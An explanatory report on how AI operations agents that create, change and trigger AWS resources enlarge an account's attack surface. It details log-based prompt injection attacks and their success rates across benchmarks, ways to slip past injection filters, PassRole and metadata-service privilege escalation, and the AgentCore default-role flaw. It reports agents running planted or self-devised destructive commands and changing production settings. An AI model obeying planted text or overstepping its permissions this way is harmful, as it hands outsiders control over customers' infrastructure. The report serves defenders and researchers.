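# Attack surface from AI agents that create, change and trigger cloud resources

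## Cloud permissions, agents and attack surface

Cloud customers rent computers, storage, databases and networks from a provider over the internet. Each thing a customer rents is a resource in the customer's account, such as a server, a database, a file store or a function, which is a small piece of code that the provider runs on demand. People and fixed programs used to create and change all these resources, but organisations now give part of this work to AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses each next step. Operations teams have begun to let agents sort alerts, read logs and apply fixes to running systems, as Podala Narasimha describes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). These agents hold permissions in the account, and their actions change what an attacker can reach. For example, an agent may create a function that accepts data from outside, or start a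 job that runs with broader permissions than the agent has.

### How a cloud account works

Most cloud services have a control plane, through which customers create, inspect, change and delete resources, and a data plane, which does the work those resources exist to do. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets and distributes the rules for moving them. Launching a server is a control-plane action, and reading a file from storage is a data-plane action. A single request to launch a server causes AWS to find a physical machine, allocate network interfaces, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add firewall rules. Misuse of the data plane exposes the data or service it reaches, while misuse of the control plane can change which code, data and permissions exist.

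Every request to the cloud comes from a principal, which can be a person, a program, a service or an agent. The request names an action and the resource it concerns. AWS authenticates the principal and then checks the request against the policies that apply, which are documents listing the actions a principal may perform, on which resources and under what conditions. According to *How IAM works*, AWS's guide to Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS denies every request by default unless a policy allows the action. If the account also has a permission ceiling, which limits what a principal can do whatever other permissions it holds, the ceiling must allow the request too. An explicit denial in any policy overrides every allowance. Permissions are fine-grained, and IAM supports over 40 actions for user identities alone. AWS evaluates each request separately and does not consider the combined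 effect of a series of allowed requests.

A role is a set of permissions that a principal or a running resource can take on temporarily. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a role does not belong to one person and has no password or lasting key; whoever takes it on receives temporary credentials. For example, a function that reads a database gets permission to do so from a role that somebody attached to it. Attaching a role to a resource, so that code on the resource acts with the role's permissions, is called passing a role.

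AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* describes a typical case in which a developer sends a request to create a function and includes a role's identifier as a parameter. AWS checks that the developer may create functions and may pass this particular role, and the request fails if either permission is missing. The role must also trust the function service and belong to the same account as the developer. The service then takes on the role every time the function runs. The developer does not need any of the role's own permissions. In AWS's example, Alice may do nothing with file storage but can pass a role that allows storage actions, and the service that receives the role can then perform those actions on her behalf.

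AWS therefore advises customers to restrict which roles each principal can pass. An administrator can write the restriction as a name pattern, such as any role name with a certain prefix, to avoid editing the policy each time somebody adds a role. The pattern also covers matching roles that its author didn't consider, including roles that do not exist yet. Passing a role creates no log entry of its own, because AWS treats it as a permission, not a request. An investigator has to look for the role's name in the log entry for the request that created or changed the resource.

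A trigger is a rule that runs a resource when an event occurs, such as a message, a file upload, a code change or a scheduled time. In Lambda, AWS's service for running functions, a connecting resource reads messages from a queue (a list of items waiting to be processed) and invokes the function (*Understand key Lambda concepts*).

Many teams manage cloud resources through infrastructure as code instead of sending control-plane requests one by one. They describe the resources they want in files, and a tool works out the changes and makes them. *My mental model of AWS*, from the technical blog cloudonaut, describes a setup in which an automated deployment pipeline starts the tool, which creates, updates or deletes resources and undoes its changes if an error occurs. An agent that can edit these files can therefore change the account without sending any control-plane requests itself.

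### The agent loop

Podala Narasimha describes an agent as working in a loop. It receives a goal, reasons over its context (the text given to the model), selects a tool and its arguments, observes the result, and repeats until it judges the goal met. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) describes a similar loop that also stops when a budget runs out or the model refuses. A tool is whatever turns the model's output into an action, such as a log search, a script or a control-plane request.

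Suppose an agent is trying to find out why a shop's orders arrive late. It searches the logs and finds that messages are piling up in a queue. This result enters the context and shapes the agent's next choice, which might be a request to create a function that counts the waiting messages. The request includes the function's code and the role to pass. In one turn of the loop, the agent has written a program, chosen the program's permissions, and placed it in the account.

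A script could create the same function, but its author would have fixed the code, the role and the conditions for creating it beforehand, and a reviewer could read all of them. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) similarly distinguishes predefined workflows, which execute fixed steps, from agents, in which the language model determines the course of action. Podala Narasimha contrasts agents with controllers, the programs that keep applications in a specified state on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. A reviewer can inspect a controller's code, but an agent's behaviour depends on a model, its instructions and every piece of content that enters the context during the task. A reviewer can therefore learn little about the requests an agent will send next week by inspecting its program, but can still inspect its permissions beforehand.

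Human operators also improvise, but Podala Narasimha distinguishes agents from them because agents do not reliably tell instructions from data. A person who finds a command in a log line can recognise it as out of place, whereas an agent may carry it out with its own credentials. Planting such text to attack an agent is called indirect prompt injection. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, where planted text can remain after the task ends. For design purposes, Podala Narasimha assumes the worst case, in which an attacker whose injection succeeds controls all of the agent's later choices of tools and arguments. The paper reports no measured rates of successful attack. Its threat model also includes harmful actions caused by model error, with no attacker present.

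### Measuring an attack surface

An attack surface is the set of points, channels and data through which an attacker can affect a system or take something from it. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally for the Windows operating system. He listed features that attackers often used, such as open network connections and guest accounts, and weighted them by expert judgement. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, recount what happened when they tried the method on Linux: they found no systematic way to assign the weights, and the choice of features rested on the history of past attacks. Their own model replaces the expert's list with a definition. A system's attack surface is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩, in which

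- M is the set of entry and exit points, the pieces of code that receive data from the system's surroundings or send data to them. Some do so indirectly: a web server's login interface takes in a password, and the authentication module to which it hands the password is an entry point as well.
- C is the set of channels by which outsiders connect to the system, such as network sockets.
- I is the set of untrusted data items, lasting data that both the system and an attacker can reach. A file that an attacker writes and the system later reads is one.

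These resources do not all matter equally. Manadhata and Wing weigh each by its damage potential, the harm that an attacker could do by using it, against the effort of acquiring the access rights needed to use it. For code, damage potential depends on the privilege with which the code runs, because an attacker who takes over the code gains that privilege. If der(r) stands for the ratio of damage potential to effort for a resource r, the measurement is again a triple:

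⟨ Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d) ⟩

with the sums running over the entry and exit points m in M, the channels c in C and the data items d in I. With made-up scores, a piece of code with damage potential 8 that anyone on the internet can call (effort 1) contributes 8 to the first sum. Restrict it to staff (effort 4) and it contributes 2.

The metric only compares similar systems, such as two versions of one product, and a large value does not mean the code has many flaws. The scores also involve judgement. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, applied the metric to two mail servers and two file-transfer servers and checked the steps of the method against a survey of twenty expert administrators. They had no tool for tracing indirect entry and exit points automatically, so their figures undercount these points.

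The terms apply fairly directly to a cloud account. Functions and servers that accept requests are entry points, public addresses and queues are channels, and stored files, messages and log entries are data items that outsiders may have written. The role attached to a function corresponds to privilege in the original metric, so passing the function a stronger role raises its damage potential even if its code does not change.

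The assumption of a fixed system does not carry over to agents that create cloud resources. Manadhata and Wing define the attack surface for one system in one environment, and they model the system as an automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of actions and a changing state. Running the machine changes its state but never adds an action to the list, whereas an agent adds an action whenever it creates a function. One could repair the model by listing in advance every function that the agent could create, each dormant until the agent creates it. The surface would then cover everything within the agent's permissions, but the list would have no practical end, since the agent also writes the code.

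Manadhata and Wing's central theorem states that if system A's attack surface includes all of system B's and more, then, other things being equal, every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has additional potential attacks. They concluded that software vendors should know that a new version that only adds features enlarges the attack surface. An agent that adds a function to a cloud account has in effect released a new version of the account, and it can do this many times a day without anyone measuring the surface again.

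Manadhata later studied attack surfaces that change, in a chapter of *Moving Target Defense II* (2013), edited by Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues. The defender keeps changing a system so that attacks that used to work stop working. Manadhata ranks disabling features or lowering their privilege as the best kind of change. He ranks purely adding features last, because every old attack still works and new ones may become possible. This ranking assumes that the defender chooses the changes, which is no longer certain with an agent in the account, because text written by an outsider may determine what the agent changes.

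### Creating, changing and triggering

When an agent creates a cloud resource, it adds terms to the sums in this measure. When it edits a resource's code, settings or permissions, or deletes the resource, it alters or removes existing terms. The surface can grow even if the number of resources stays constant. For example, if an agent opens a private file store to the public, the effort needed to reach it drops to almost nothing. A change can also shrink the surface, as many security fixes do.

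Triggering a resource means making it run, either by calling it or by causing an event that a trigger responds to. Running a function need not add a resource or change a ratio, so measurements taken before and after can be the same even though code has run with the permissions of the function's role on data that somebody supplied. Manadhata and Wing define a potential attack as a sequence of actions, at least one of which moves data into or out of the system, and a triggered run can be a step in such a sequence.

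Real tasks mix these kinds of action. For example, an agent that connects a function to a queue creates a trigger. The function then runs whenever messages arrive, perhaps weeks after the agent finished its task.

### An example account

Consider an invented online shop with a single cloud account. For each order, the shop's website puts a message on a queue called the orders queue. The shop employs an operations agent, and the agent's policy allows it to

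- (a) read the logs, which include text that visitors typed into the website;
- (b) create functions and pass them any role whose name starts with "app-";
- (c) connect functions to the orders queue;
- (d) change the code of existing functions.

Three roles in the account have names that fit the pattern.

| Role | What it permits | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|
| app-web | Reading the product list | Functions behind the website |
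| app-billing | Reading payments | A function that runs every night |
| app-migrate | Reading the orders queue and editing access policies | Nowhere; it is left over from a migration |

All three roles trust the function service, so a function can run with any of them. Permission (d) covers only code, so the agent cannot replace the role of an existing function. No policy allows the agent to read payments, edit access policies or start a function directly, and the account denies any action that no policy allows. The agent has no permission ceiling. It has each of the four permissions for an ordinary reason. It needs logs to find faults, new functions and queue connections to automate repairs, and access to existing code to correct it. The administrator chose the prefix "app-" to avoid editing the policy for every new application.

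## How outside text comes to direct an agent's cloud actions

When a website cannot process a request, it usually logs the error with the input that caused it. Anyone who can cause an error can therefore write text into the log. An agent that reads the log to diagnose a fault may follow this text as a repair instruction. An outsider needs no permissions in the cloud account to attempt this kind of indirect prompt injection.

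### From an error message to a repair

The most complete test of this route comes from Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, first released in 2025. One of their targets was SocialNet, an imitation social network with an agent that responded to incidents and ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The attack went as follows:

1. The outsider asked the site to follow a user who did not exist, and entered a sentence in place of the user's name. The sentence blamed the site's "page not found" errors on its web server and recommended upgrading the server from a particular software source, which the outsider controlled.
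2. The site rejected the request and logged the error, including the supposed name.
3. The outsider sent many more faulty requests. More than 100 errors within a minute set off an alert, and the alert started the agent.
4. The agent looked at performance figures and then fetched the web server's logs, where it read the sentence.
5. The agent gave the outsider's explanation as the cause of the fault and adopted the recommended upgrade as the repair.

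Software from that source could have contained any code the outsider chose. The agent also looked up which version of the server software was running and added it to the diagnosis. That detail, which was not in the planted sentence, makes the false diagnosis more convincing to a person reviewing it.

An attacker can plant text in a site's logs without knowing which inputs the site logs. Pasquini and colleagues wrote a program that finds a site's pages and forms, then sends malformed requests with the planted text in every field it can change. On SocialNet, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text. Some agents run on a schedule or start when somebody files a ticket, so an attacker does not always have to trigger an alert.

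The main experiment combined three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs, with five runs of each combination. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted, and the researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes. The success rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel booking application where outsiders could get text only into the records of requested web addresses, and the encoding garbled it.

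The wording of the planted text mattered a great deal. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten stock injection phrases on SocialNet. Every attempt failed, and in about half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o mini, a small model, when it classified security logs. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions never got a malicious entry labelled as harmless, but falsely claiming to be a security administrator did so for 68% of entries when the model had no defences. The model had no tools, so a successful attack led only to a wrong report.

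Planted text may also work less often when more text surrounds it. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a planted entry among 10 log entries succeeded in 60.4% of runs on average. In two tests with 100 entries, the rates were 1.2% and 0.0%, although the planted text reached the model every time. The success rate against an agent that reads long stretches of log may therefore be lower than the 90% figure.

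### The confused deputy

A program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf is called a confused deputy. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write in that directory.

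The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and it had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence.

An agent in a cloud account holds credentials from its operator and reads text from many other people. When it sends a control-plane request, AWS checks the agent's permissions, but nothing in the request shows that a website visitor's text prompted it. If somebody misleads an agent that can only read logs and report on them, it can do little harm. If an administrator later lets it create functions, the same mistake can change the account, even though the agent's program is the same. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, call this a confused deputy problem inherent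 in using language models to analyse logs.

The comparison is imperfect. Tymshare's customer entered a file name where the compiler expected one, but nobody expects a log entry to contain instructions, so the agent also mistakes data for a command. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file and did not have one. This remedy only partly protects agents, because an agent that holds capabilities for several functions and roles still chooses among them after reading the log, and planted text can influence that choice.

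### Other text that outsiders can write

Logs are one of several inputs that mix useful evidence with text from people the operator has no reason to trust.

| Input | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Application logs | Anyone whose request causes an error |
| Tickets and chat messages | Anyone who can file a ticket or post in the channel |
| Build output (messages printed while software is assembled) | Authors of the code and of the outside libraries it uses |
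| Responses from outside services | Whoever runs or has taken over the service |
| Resource names and labels | Any principal that can create or label a resource |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool |

Unlike the other inputs, tool descriptions are where the agent learns what it can do, and it reads them before it starts on the evidence. Attackers can also plant instructions in the agent's own software, as happened with an Amazon Q programming extension.

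*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks delivered through tickets, alerts, logs, chat messages and runbooks (written repair procedures). Its 80 attack scenarios included false claims that a manager had approved a change or that an emergency had suspended the normal rules. Each scenario was run on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which had to choose a single tool. Without defences, the models chose an unsafe tool in 82.5% of cases, and adding safety instructions to the prompt cut this to about 26%. These rates are weak evidence about the larger models that an operations team would probably use. The benchmark also assumes that attackers cannot alter the list of tools, and it does not test resource labels.

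### How often agents run planted commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how larger models respond to text planted in cloud logs and similar records. The benchmark has 42 test texts, or payloads, of which 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless controls. Shah stored them in real AWS resources, surrounded by realistic content, in five categories: application logs, error reports, build output, records of account activity and function logs. The planted commands would have expanded permissions, copied data out, changed settings, created resources or run outside code. Some payloads were openly presented as overrides, while others imitated ordinary repair notes or hid the command by splitting it up.

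Eight models received the payloads under three sets of instructions:

- Under the active condition, the prompt told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- Under the passive condition, the prompt added that the agent should report its findings and not carry out any fixes.
- Under the encouraged condition, the prompt told the agent to carry out a fix directly once it had identified one.

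Each model received each payload five times under each condition, for a total of 160 attack trials per model and condition. The agent had tools to read records and run commands, but the test program intercepted every command before it took effect. Shah counted a hijack if the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly. The table gives the results for the active condition.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the injection | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
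|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

The passive condition made a large difference. Llama still ran the planted command in 30.0% of trials, but Gemini's rate fell to 1.9% and every other model's to 0.6% or less. An operator who only wants a diagnosis can remove much of the risk with a one-sentence instruction, although it also rules out automatic repairs. Encouraging the agent to act did not consistently increase hijacks. On the six payloads that would have run outside code, GPT-4o's hijacks rose from 22 in 30 trials under the active condition to 28 under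 the encouraged one, while Llama's fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model ran any of these six payloads under any condition.

### Detecting an injection and resisting it

A model can recognise planted text and still do something dangerous. Claude Sonnet flagged the injection in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but in 31 trials it ran other dangerous commands that it had devised while investigating. In one case, Gemini recognised a payload as suspicious, removed the address the command would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. An alarm based on the model's own warnings would not have prevented either kind of action.

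Some models run dangerous commands without any attack. The ten harmless control logs contained realistic errors, and some were reports of resolved incidents that listed the steps already taken. Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials with these logs, and Claude Opus did so in 9. Claude Opus ran dangerous commands slightly more often on the harmless logs (18%) than on logs with an attack (15.6%), so its overall rate on attacks does not show that the planted text caused the commands. Claude Sonnet ran none on the harmless logs, so the planted text is a more likely cause of the 31 it ran on logs with an attack. Both comparisons are rough because there were only ten controls.

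Shah's results also depend heavily on the individual payload. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always resisted a payload that openly announced an override and always ran a disguised one that cited an invented company procedure. If repeated trials with the same text tend to end the same way, 160 trials provide less information than 160 different attacks would, and Shah's error margins, such as 80% to 91% for Llama, are too narrow for predicting results on new payloads.

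Shah's tests have other limits. Shah wrote the payloads by hand and used unvalidated text patterns to sort dangerous commands from safe ones. Because the test program intercepted the commands, the results do not show whether an account's permissions would have stopped them. The agents could propose any command, whereas a company's agent may have a narrower set of tools. Shah did not test any agents in production use. The tests date from 9 and 10 April 2026, and there appears to be no published rerun on newer models.

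Results from other tests suggest that newer models resist injection better, though unevenly. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives figures, apparently Anthropic's own, for attackers who could try up to 15 times. They succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the attempts were independent, a 3.1% chance would add up to about 38% over 15 attempts:

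1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

The reported 20.0% is much lower, which fits the pattern in LogJack that a model tends to respond to the same attack the same way each time, whether it resists or follows it. An attacker therefore gains less from repeating an attack than from finding a different one. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against using agents where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. In his view, even 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

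### Filters on what the agent reads

Cloud providers sell filters that scan text for injections before or after it reaches a model. Shah ran LogJack's 32 attack payloads through several of them. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one, which contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless control. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it never examined the logs. The filters recognised the same payloads when Shah removed the surrounding log format.

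Shah's explanation is that developers train such filters on typical injection phrases, and that timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted command look like ordinary operational text. Pasquini and colleagues also got their false diagnoses past Microsoft's filter and two others, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and the research system DataSentinel. Their stock phrases had failed, so together these results suggest that filters are best at catching the attacks that models already tend to resist. Providers may have improved their filters since these tests, but attackers can also adapt.

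Combining several defences works better than filtering alone but still leaves gaps. Pandey and Bhujang separated log fields from instructions, removed suspicious phrases and restricted the form of the model's answer. The strongest combination reduced average attack success from 26.6% to 11.8%. Karanjai and colleagues report that layered defences reduced attack success by 90.4% on three production models, where attacks had succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. They also split planted instructions across several log entries to get past filters that examine one entry at a time, and this succeeded in 76.4% of cases.

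Pasquini and colleagues' program, AIOpsShield, removes outside text without trying to judge whether it is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, the program sends a marker word through every input it can find and builds a template for each kind of log record in which the word appears. Once the agent is running, the program replaces outside text in matching records with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused many errors.

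The researchers found that AIOpsShield stopped every attack from the main experiment without noticeably reducing the agent's ability to solve incidents, but it protects only the records for which it has templates. Pasquini and colleagues assume that an application's possible log messages are fixed and known before the agent starts work. An agent that creates functions or changes their code can break this assumption, because new code can write new kinds of log messages.

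### Agents with real tools

LogJack gives agents a small set of tools and never lets a command take effect. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GrantBox, an isolated test environment where agents use real tools. GrantBox connects an agent to ten servers that provide tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Together the servers offer 122 tools that need sensitive permissions. Three of the servers manage cloud systems and databases, including two for Alibaba Cloud, and the others handle tasks such as email, notes, files and web research.

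A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. Each malicious request included a plausible reason for carrying it out, to help it blend in with the task. The researchers paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which they inserted while the agent worked, as if they came from outside content. This gave 500 attack cases for each combination of model and agent design. The four models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, all without added defences.

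The average attack success rate was 90.55% for agents that chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and 79.05% for agents that wrote a full plan first. The researchers think the plan helped agents keep to the original task. With a plan, the rate for Gemini fell the most, from 94.6% to 74.6%, but the rate for DeepSeek rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%. Attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure, which are the most relevant to a cloud account, succeeded 82% to 91% of the time without a plan and 68% to 83% with one. According to the researchers, models were more likely to ask for confirmation when an action looked irreversible.

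These rates are far higher than most of LogJack's, but the two studies measured different things. Shah counted only exact matches with a planted command as hijacks, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they judged success. GrantBox's attacks also include less harmful actions, such as marking an unfinished task as done. They are written as well-argued requests and encountered during long tasks with many tools, while LogJack's are placed in log text that an agent reads to find a fault. The studies have no model in common, so their results cannot show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the tests.

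Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models are safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Pasquini and colleagues found GPT-4.1 more resistant than GPT-4o, and reasoned that better models notice when a log entry makes no sense. Both effects could be real, and which is stronger may depend on how well the planted text fits the task. Each study compares too few models to settle the question.

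### The shop's logs

Permission (a) in the example account exposes the operations agent to the same attack. Suppose a visitor to the shop's website enters a false diagnosis in the delivery address field, blaming the orders queue for delays and recommending a new function to clear it. The website cannot process the address and logs it with the error. Later, an employee asks the agent why orders are arriving late. The agent searches the logs and finds the false diagnosis.

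The visitor cannot send control-plane requests, but the agent can. If it accepts the diagnosis, it can create the function under permission (b), connect it to the queue under (c), or change the code of an existing function under (d). Podala Narasimha assumes a worst case in which the visitor decides how the agent uses all three permissions. An administrator who reviews permission (a) on its own sees only the right to read. Under Manadhata and Wing's measure, writing a log entry would count as taking almost no effort, and the entry's damage potential would depend on everything else the agent is allowed to do.

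The shop could take away permission (a), but then the agent could not find faults. It could tell the agent to report problems without fixing them, which worked well for most models in LogJack, but then repairs would no longer be automatic. It could also replace visitors' text in the logs with labels, since the agent rarely needs their exact words to work out why a queue is full. This would cover the log messages that the website writes today, but if the agent then creates a function that logs every order the function cannot process, customers' text can reach the agent again through a message the shop has no template for.

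## What an agent adds when it creates a resource

A server created by an agent has a network address, a disk and logs, and it may have a role whose credentials every program on the server can use. It keeps running until somebody stops it. An attacker can use each of these features, and the agent may not have chosen any of them, since a creation request can leave most settings blank for AWS or the agent's tools to fill with defaults.

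### The parts of a new resource

The address determines who can send data to the server. In AWS's default network, a new server gets a public internet address unless somebody changes that setting. The default firewall rules stop outsiders from connecting, but an agent building a website has to change them to let visitors in. A function has no public address until somebody gives it one.

New resources often include stored data, which may end up somewhere the customer did not intend. AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) describes a flaw in a plug-in for AWS Security Agent, a service that uses AI to review code. The plug-in did not check who owned the storage bucket (a named file store) it used. Only one customer at a time can hold a given bucket name, so an outsider who predicted the name could register it first. The outsider might then have obtained an archive of the customer's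 source code, including any credentials in it and the infrastructure state (an infrastructure-as-code tool's record of the resources it manages).

Logs can hold private text as well as planted text. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026), a library for building agents copied every user's prompt and every complete response into the customer's logs without masking anything. This exposed the conversations to anyone in the account who could read those logs, which operations agents often can. The flaw would also have given strangers another way to put text in front of an operations agent, since whatever they typed to one agent went into logs that a second agent might read.

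The last part is the resource's lifetime. An agent's task may take ten minutes, but what it created stays in the account until somebody deletes it. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), the chief executive of Token Security says the company found that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it examined had never been used since their creation and still had working credentials. He compares them to the forgotten service accounts of older systems, but thinks they are harder to spot because the access sits in a tool's settings behind a chat window. Token Security sells identity security, so it has a commercial interest in the figure. The figure also covers only chatbots, many of them made by business users, so it is weak evidence of how long servers and functions stay in use.

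### Passing a role to a new server

The remaining parts, the identity and its credentials, depend on the role that the creator passes. This matters in AWS, for example, where a well-documented pair of permissions lets a principal pass a role and launch a server.

- With only the permission to pass a role, the principal can do nothing new. Passing happens inside a request to create or change a resource, and the principal has no right to send one.
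- With only the permission to launch a server, the principal can run its own programs in the customer's network and at the customer's expense. The server has no role, so the programs have no permissions in the account.
- With both, the principal can launch a server with a role attached and include a script that runs when the server first starts. The script can do anything the role allows, and the principal never has to log in to the server.

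As with functions, the principal needs none of the role's permissions, so a principal with few permissions can launch a server with many. An administrator who reviews the two permissions separately could reasonably approve both.

How much the pair is worth depends on which roles already exist. A useful role must meet four conditions:

1. The principal's permission to pass roles covers it.
2. It trusts the server service. A role that trusts only the function service will not work on a server.
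3. It belongs to an instance profile, the wrapper that AWS requires for attaching a role to a server. AWS's web console creates one automatically along with a role for servers, but other tools may not.
4. It allows something that the principal cannot do itself.

If no role in the account meets all four, the pair gives the principal no extra permissions. Adding a role later can change that, even if the principal's policy stays the same.

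The same idea can be put more generally. Let A(p) be the set of actions that principal p's own policies allow, and let R(p) be the set of roles that p can pass to a resource on which it can then get code to run. The actions within p's reach are at least

A(p) ∪ ⋃ A(r), for all r in R(p)

An administrator who reads only p's policy sees A(p) but not the second term. That term can be much larger, and it can grow again if a role in R(p) is itself allowed to create resources and pass roles to them.

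Newer services have their own versions of the pair. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's agent-hosting platform, runs agents, code interpreters and web browsers on small virtual machines, each of which can have a role. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, a detection rule for security teams, warns that an attacker who can pass a role and create an AgentCore resource can give the resource a privileged role, then invoke it to act with that role's permissions. AWS logs the creation requests by default, so defenders can at least see when a resource with a role is created.

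BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports that a single permission lets an attacker read the credentials of any existing AgentCore resource's role, bypassing the agent, its model and its safeguards. This method limits the attacker to roles that resources already have, whereas creating a new resource lets the attacker choose which role to pass to it.

### How code inside a resource gets credentials

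A program on a server normally gets the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that answers only requests from the machine itself. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that AgentCore's virtual machines also get credentials through their own metadata service, whichever network mode the customer has chosen. Code inside a code interpreter can therefore get the credentials even when the interpreter is cut off from the internet.

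With this arrangement, developers don't have to store passwords in their programs. But an attacker who can make any program on the machine send a request, and can see the response, may be able to obtain the credentials. This technique is called server-side request forgery. An agent with a tool for fetching web pages is an obvious target because it is designed to send requests on other people's behalf.

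An attacker may also get code to run on the machine directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* summarises two flaws in AgentCore's Python library that BeyondTrust described in September 2026. The library had a helper for installing software packages in a code interpreter. A specially written package name made the helper run a command, which the researchers used to read the role's credentials. AWS replaced the helper's list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule. BeyondTrust found a way around that too, and AWS fixed it in a later version.

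The isolation between the virtual machines held throughout. Credentials could be exposed only if an attacker could influence the input, the library version was vulnerable, and the code interpreter had a role attached. The input could have come from a package name that an agent picked up from untrusted content, and AWS now advises customers never to pass package names written by a model to the helper. BeyondTrust advises against attaching a role to code that needs no access to AWS, so that there are no role credentials to steal.

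### The AgentCore default role

Developers often accept whatever role a tool creates for them, and AgentCore shows how much attack surface that can add. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* describes AgentCorruption, a series of tests that began with one prompt to a publicly accessible AgentCore agent. The prompt gave the researchers access to the metadata service, the agent's cloud identity and its container image (the package that holds the agent's software).

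According to SC Media's summary of a report in The Register, the first step worked because AgentCore used version 1 of the metadata service, which answers a simple request from any program on the machine. The prompt led the agent to send one. Version 2 requires the program to get a session token first, through a different type of request, which an attacker usually cannot trigger by controlling only the address that an agent fetches. But an attacker who can run code on the machine can get the token and then query the service, so version 2 would not have stopped the package-name attack.

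The second weakness was the default role. With the credentials stolen from one public agent, Zenity Labs could find and invoke any other agent in the same region of the account, including those the customer had never exposed to the internet. The researchers could also read and delete those agents' private conversations, and take over the agents by altering the chat history. SC Media reports that the role also let them download other agents' container images and inspect the source code.

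Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined how such a role is created. AgentCore's starter toolkit can create one automatically when a developer deploys an agent. The toolkit's default policy gave the role access to the memory where agents store their conversations. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, which dates the research to April 2026, the policy had a wildcard where it should have had the identifier of a single memory. So every agent with the default role could read and alter every other agent's memory.

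The effect grows quickly with the number of agents. If an account has n agents and all of them have the default role, there are n(n − 1) ways for one agent to reach another's memory, or 90 for ten agents. No particular task required any of these connections, and nobody approved them individually. A developer who runs the toolkit could at least read the policy it produces, but possibly nobody reads it when an operations agent runs the toolkit.

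Zenity Labs reported its findings to AWS in December 2025. By February 2026, AWS had moved AgentCore to version 2 of the metadata service, but SC Media reports that the excessive permissions remained until September 2026. Developers who used the toolkit during those nine months may still have the roles it created, because changing the default does not necessarily change existing roles. SecureW2 quotes AWS as advising against automatically created roles in production. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* describes a check for agents whose settings do not require version 2, which is sensible to run on older agents.

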